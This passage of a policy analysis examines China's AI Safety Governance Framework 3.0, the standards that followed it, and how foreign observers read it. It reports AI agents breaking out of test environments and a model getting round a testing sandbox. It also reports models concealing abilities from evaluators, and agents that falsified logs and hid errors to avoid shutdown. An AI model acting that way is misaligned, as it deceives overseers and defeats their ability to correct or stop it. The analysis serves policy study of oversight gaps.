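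Item 2.2.3(c) describes an agent with a legitimate task that breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack on its own and carries out the attack. In a severe case, this could cause a widespread incident without warning. According to the accompanying box, developers give an agent access to networks, files and the means to run programs. If the limits on its behaviour, its isolation and live monitoring are all inadequate, a fault in its reasoning turns directly into action. The framework also reports that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations and broken out of test environments.

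### The regulatory sandbox and the appendix on agents

Principle 1.1 calls for tolerance towards AI research and applications, and proposes regulatory sandboxes as one way to provide it. The stated purpose is to give new technology room for error and correction. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under official supervision, usually with few customers and for a limited time, and the regulator may relax some rules in return. The idea began in finance. Measure 4.3, which is one of the governance measures rather than the technical countermeasures, calls for a sandbox mechanism that is "flexible, dynamic, and controllable".

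Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the two bodies named in the notice, described the sandbox to CCTV News as support for innovation. He mentioned it together with a promise in principle 1.2 that governance will "run alongside" the technology and keep adjusting. China has no general AI law, and such trials would also let regulators learn about agents before writing binding rules for them.

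In the box on cyberattacks, "sandbox" instead means a closed computing environment that should keep a program away from everything outside. A regulatory sandbox limits how many customers a faulty product can harm, but it does not contain an agent that finds a gap in the network. A trial of a capable agent would therefore also need technical isolation. The cases in 3.0 largely concern failures of such isolation.

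Appendix 2, "Agentic AI risk management framework", is nine pages long in the Chinese text, one and a half times as long as the section on technical countermeasures for all risks. The other two appendices, on grading risks and on trustworthy AI, are much shorter.

### Whether the remedies have kept pace

Version 3.0 has a separate section of technical countermeasures for each class of risk, so those for loss of control are now split across three sections: 3.1 covers the behaviour of models, 3.2 covers agents and cyberattacks, and 3.3 covers escape from human control. (The English table of contents calls the third class of risk both "secondary" and "derivative", but the Chinese term is the same.) The lengths of these sections in the English text roughly indicate the drafters' priorities.

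| Class of risk | Pages on the risks | Pages on technical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | 6 | 4 |
| Application | 10 | 5 |
| Derivative | 3 | 3 |

Application risks, which include agents, have the longest descriptions relative to their countermeasures. Counting the agents appendix, which is 14 pages in English, as countermeasures would reverse that, though page counts don't measure whether the countermeasures would work.

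Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Data and Technology Support Centre, told CCTV News that compliance testing still needs work, and that China urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These are older and simpler problems than a model that misleads its examiners. If routine tests for them are still missing, tests for hidden abilities are unlikely to be common.

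Li described an evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. This should catch a company that conceals bad results. It offers less protection against a model that conceals its abilities, since the model could underperform whether the company, the third party or the regulator is testing it. Li also wants the content and scope of tests to change as the technology develops, which would help somewhat by making the tests harder for a model to recognise.

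The models themselves showed a similar imbalance before 3.0 appeared. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that evaluates frontier models, summed up its results for the first quarter of 2026 in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* as "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates".

The description of the risk has therefore probably improved more than the ability to deal with it. Version 3.0 shows a much better understanding of loss of control than 1.0 did, and places it where developers have to consider it. But principle 1.5 relies on monitoring, warnings and emergency response, which all require someone to notice that a model is misbehaving, and the box on deception gives reasons to doubt that anyone would.

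### A yardstick for regulators

Whether companies act on 3.0 depends partly on how officials use it. Wen told CCTV News that the text is not mandatory, but that regulators can measure companies against it, so companies should make sure they meet it first. The English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), is a little weaker and says that regulators "may follow this guideline". Wen also expects companies that adopt the recommendations to gain users' trust.

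His prediction is plausible, given that TC260 already offers its voluntary standard on generative AI to the authorities as a reference. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV News about another route. Industry bodies could collect examples of good practice, pass incident reports to users and security firms, and write group standards that might later become industry or national standards.

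Some parts of 3.0 would be easier to check companies against than others. An inspector can check whether a company limits its agents' permissions and verifies the tools they call. Item 2.1.1(d) gives no threshold for deception or hidden abilities, and a company whose model had fooled its evaluators could honestly report that it had found no problem.

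## Which standards followed, and how the framework is read abroad

Foreign readers disagree about who TC260 wrote the framework for. A text written for other governments would mainly show how China wants to appear, while one written for Chinese ministries and companies would be better evidence of what officials worry about and which rules they may write next. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, weighed both readings in October 2025, a month after version 2.0 appeared.

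### Diplomacy or a plan for home

Some of their evidence suggests that the framework has a diplomatic purpose. Version 2.0 describes 1.0 as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 issued both versions with an official English translation, and a few passages call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new threats.

However, CAC chose to release version 2.0 during its cybersecurity week, "a thoroughly domestic event", rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. At the UN meetings, China presented a separate initiative urging other countries to spread AI through their economies as China does. Standards for use inside China had also followed version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy. Abroad, it lets China lead by example but lays no groundwork for a specific agreement.

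The English translation is weaker evidence of diplomacy than it looks, because foreign companies that sell in China need one too. SESEC sent its European readers TC260's own English translation of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The release date is also weak evidence. Cybersecurity week takes place every September, so an annual update would probably come out then regardless of its audience. Version 3.0 was released at the event shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and Concordia AI headed its newsletter "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". The standards are a better test of the Carnegie reading than the translation or the release date.

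### What TC260 and MIIT have produced

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)", which mapped the existing and future standards that would put the framework into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, which covers that quarter, mentions "frontier risks in technical standards plans", probably a reference to this draft.

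The standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is the only mandatory one to have come into force. It works together with government measures on labelling. Article 10 of those measures, which the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree quotes in its *人工智能月刊* (2026), requires users to declare AI-generated content when they post it and forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels. Sheehan and Singer treat labelling as an early sign that the framework is turning into rules. But CAC's regulation on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, already required labels on some AI content, so CAC would probably have wanted a labelling standard even without the framework.

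The link is much clearer for risk grading. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on the subject. By spring 2026 a draft was ready for comment, according to the agenda in SESEC (2026).

The draft guide on the security of AI applications, which TC260's secretariat put out for comment in January 2026, builds on the framework most directly. It tells organisations to use version 2.0 to help identify risks. For example, a hospital that wants a system to recommend drug doses would list the risks, then place the system on the five-level scale. It would also rate the maturity of the safety work at each company that builds or runs the system, and no company's rating may fall below the system's risk level. If the system is at level four and the software supplier at level three, the supplier must improve or the hospital must find another.

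This procedure depends on two standards that TC260 has not finished, one for grading applications and one for rating companies' maturity. The company-rating standard became a formal project on 1 June 2026, along with a security standard for code-generation services. Merits & Tree reports that the maturity ratings will cover general security, training, deployment, service and maintenance.

TC260 has also moved quickly on AI agents. In spring 2026 it published a 90-page report on them, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report describes 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* records that TC260 issued guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents. Digital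 Policy Alert also lists a two-week consultation, which TC260 opened in late July, on how agents should interact securely.

MIIT is contributing a safety benchmark for generative models. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry was still recruiting companies and experts to help build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

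| Document | Latest known stage | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System (V1.0) | Draft, January 2025 | No |
| Labelling of AI-generated content (GB 45438-2025) | In force | Yes |
| Security of generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025) | In force | Voluntary, with force through registration |
| Grading of AI applications | Draft for comment, spring 2026 | No |
| Guide to application security | Draft for comment, January 2026 | No |
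| Maturity ratings; code generation services | Formal projects, June 2026 | No; both will be recommended standards |
| Deployment and use of agents | Issued July 2026 | No |
| Interaction between agents | Consultation ended August 2026 | No |
| MIIT's model benchmark | Recruiting partners, July 2026 | No |

The Carnegie reading fits this list well. The grading standard and the application guide both came from version 2.0, and Chinese organisations are their obvious users. The guide's drafters include two large state banks, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. However, the standards that already affect companies most originated before the framework, which suggests that TC260 used the framework partly to organise work already under way.

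### The comparison with NIST

Sheehan and Singer liken the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both are non-binding guidance that can inform later standards or rules. But NIST's framework is arranged by what an organisation should do (govern, map, measure and manage risks), while TC260's lists risks and gives countermeasures for each.

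Some analysts expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States. This is plausible because a deputy director of CAC chairs TC260, so one agency can have a risk listed, commission a standard on it and then enforce a regulation that refers to the standard. In the United States, by contrast, NIST does not regulate AI companies.

A year later, the evidence for the prediction is mixed. TC260 drafts quickly, but the labelling standard is the only binding result so far. The grading standard reached the comment stage about six months after the call for drafters, and anything built on it has to wait. TC260 has also proposed or begun to draft mandatory standards on agents and human-like services, which would support the prediction more strongly if completed.

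Some sector regulators have already acted. On 18 June 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued guidance on AI for banks and insurers. Merits & Tree's summary lists risk grading, controls on admitting high-risk applications, and human supervision and intervention at key points in those applications. The regulator also said it would punish violations. These measures are close to what version 2.0 called on sector regulators to do, but the summary does not mention the framework, and a financial regulator could have drawn risk grading from its own rules.

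### Carnegie's criticisms

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0's remedy for risks from open models "unsatisfying" because it is little more than better assessment of how flaws spread. Version 3.0 goes further by naming prohibited acts in the download and use of open models, according to CCTV News. A company that wants a regulator's approval may respect the list, but the list does no more than 2.0 did to deal with criminals.

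They also found China's system for evaluating frontier risks immature and behind that of the United States. MIIT's research centre agrees at least that the system is immature. The centre justified its benchmark by saying that current frameworks do not meet the needs of safety governance and that industry lacks a standard testing platform.

Their broadest criticism is that China still prioritises development over safety, in rhetoric and in practice. They add that detailed work on risks and countermeasures may be giving substance to talk that had been mostly symbolic. The standards support both points. TC260 is doing the detailed work, but most of it leaves developers free to release a model regardless of its test results.

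### A worked example: generative AI services

The standard GB/T 45654-2025 shows how a voluntary text can decide whether a company may launch a product. It grew out of a TC260 technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, which set out the tests in numbers:

- The bank of test questions should hold at least 2,000 questions and cover 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
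- A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. In a sample of at least 300, it must refuse at least 95 percent.
- A third bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer, many of them about Chinese politics, culture and history. In a sample of at least 300, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

With the minimum samples, a chatbot can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and may refuse at most 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The last limit prevents a company from passing by having its model refuse everything sensitive.

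These numbers matter because a company that ignored TC260-003 would struggle to register a chatbot for the public. White & Case's *AI watch global regulatory tracker China* describes the Interim Measures of 2023 as China's first specific administrative regulation on generative AI services. Under the measures, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with CAC. Under TC260-003, providers were to use its tests for that assessment and submit the results when they registered.

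The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", from calls to overthrow the state to violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial offences such as the theft of trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, for a minimum of 850, and each risk in the other three needs at least 20, for a minimum of 280.

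All of these tests assess what a model writes, so an agent could pass every one and later disable the script meant to shut it down.

### Whether any standard tests for loss of control

None of the finished standards and drafts described above includes a test for loss of control, as far as their published contents show. The application guide comes closest, with a principle that final control must belong to humans. Under the guide, organisations should plan for one-click takeover, a return to earlier versions and emergency shutdown, and machines that work near people should have a stop control that is easy to operate by hand.

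The guide's section on testing covers things other than these controls. For systems that generate content, testers check protection against illegal, misleading or inaccurate output. They check that robots avoid unplanned collisions and do not shake violently or keep freezing. For systems involved in major decisions, they assess explainability and resistance to interference, and look for hidden backdoors. The list does not include a test of whether the stop button works while the system is busy.

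MIIT's benchmark has the same gap. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. "Value alignment" could include a model's willingness to accept correction, but the problems Chen reports are hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, as TC260-003 does, so the ministry's centre probably reused that older list.

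The first test will most likely come in standards for agents. Concordia AI reads the 90-page report as mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but sees some concern about human control in its measures on autonomy limits and system intervention. One of the proposed standards covers security testing for agents. In May 2026 CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

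Drafters could draw on existing test methods. Concordia AI describes a study from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that put ten frontier models in situations where only a malicious act would complete the task. Eight misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. When faced with being shut down, agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. A standard could adopt such scenarios and set a maximum rate of misbehaviour, as TC260-003 did for chatbots, although the results would be less reliable if models recognised the test.

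Official priorities may explain the delay better than technical difficulty does. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That estimate looks weaker since August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Chinese standards do not yet test for this kind of behaviour.

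The standards the Chinese government promised in November 2026 could close the gap. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, says they will cover AI from development to deployment and that observers think they target AI that escapes human control. The reports give no timetable.

### Readers with business in China

European standards observers and law firms pay less attention to motives, because their readers need to know what to comply with. SESEC predicted that the grading scheme in 2.0 would lead to a burst of new national and sector standards, and noted that TC260 was inviting experts to work on the main one. For a European manufacturer, that invitation may matter more than the list of risks, because it offers a chance to comment before the text is final.

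Lawyers at DLA Piper also took the first version seriously, publishing a fairly long note, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2024), three days after the framework's release. White & Case, by contrast, introduces China's rules through the Interim Measures. Both approaches make sense for clients, since the measures set out what a company must do now and the framework helps it guess what a regulator will ask next.

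In 2024, Geopolitechs presented version 1.0 of the framework as a bid "to Lead Global Standards". A year later, it described version 2.0 as an operational manual and attributed the diplomatic role to China's new international AI organisation. The second reading fits the standards much better.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

Sceptics doubt that Chinese officials and foreign researchers mean the same thing by safety. Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States, argues that the Chinese debate weighs speed against political control, rather than against safety as the American debate does. Her clearest evidence is a September 2026 essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. He listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, which included the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger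 Party leadership and domestic technology, but not for slower development. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI. She accepts that China has researchers who work on frontier risks but finds that they have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies.

Geopolitics also affects what Chinese officials call a threat. The Straits Times reports that, in the same month, Chen Yixin named American models as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, warns that competition with the United States gives China reasons to put safety second. It also says readers should distinguish censorship from technical safety research.

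The chatbot tests support much of this, since the only detailed pass marks concern what models say, and a large share of the questions cover politically sensitive content. Lee's account of companies' incentives is also convincing, because a Chinese developer can lose its business over a forbidden answer, but no standard yet penalises a model that resists shutdown.

An opinion piece in Time argues in reply that China takes AI safety seriously and that Americans should not use China as an excuse to avoid rules of their own. It treats China's focus on content and social harms as an approach to governance worth studying. That is a reasonable argument about American policy, but it does not show that Chinese regulators can handle an AI model that deceives its testers.

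Sheehan and Singer offer a stronger answer. They agree that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules and probably will continue to, but they point out that an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. A government determined to keep power therefore has its own reason to fear such systems, and its concern can be sincere even if its motives aren't liberal. Lee's question still matters for censorship and surveillance, where the Party's interests differ from those of users, but it matters less for a model that copies itself to other machines, which would be a problem for anyone.

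Language meant for a Chinese audience also counts against the idea that the safety talk is for show. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down.

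### Version 3.0 abroad

Few people outside China have assessed version 3.0 in detail. A Straits Times article published on the day of the release discussed only the first two versions. A Concordia AI newsletter is devoted to version 3.0, but it comes from Beijing.

In *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, published ten days after the release, Cowhig (2026) disagrees with Thorbecke's plea for a slower race. Cowhig, who translates Chinese policy texts, calls talk of an AI doomsday a distraction and stresses the leadership's interest in AI that serves Xi Jinping's ideology. This emphasis on ideology fits the content rules well, but it does not explain why a committee under CAC would describe models that rewrite their own shutdown scripts, a risk unrelated to ideology.
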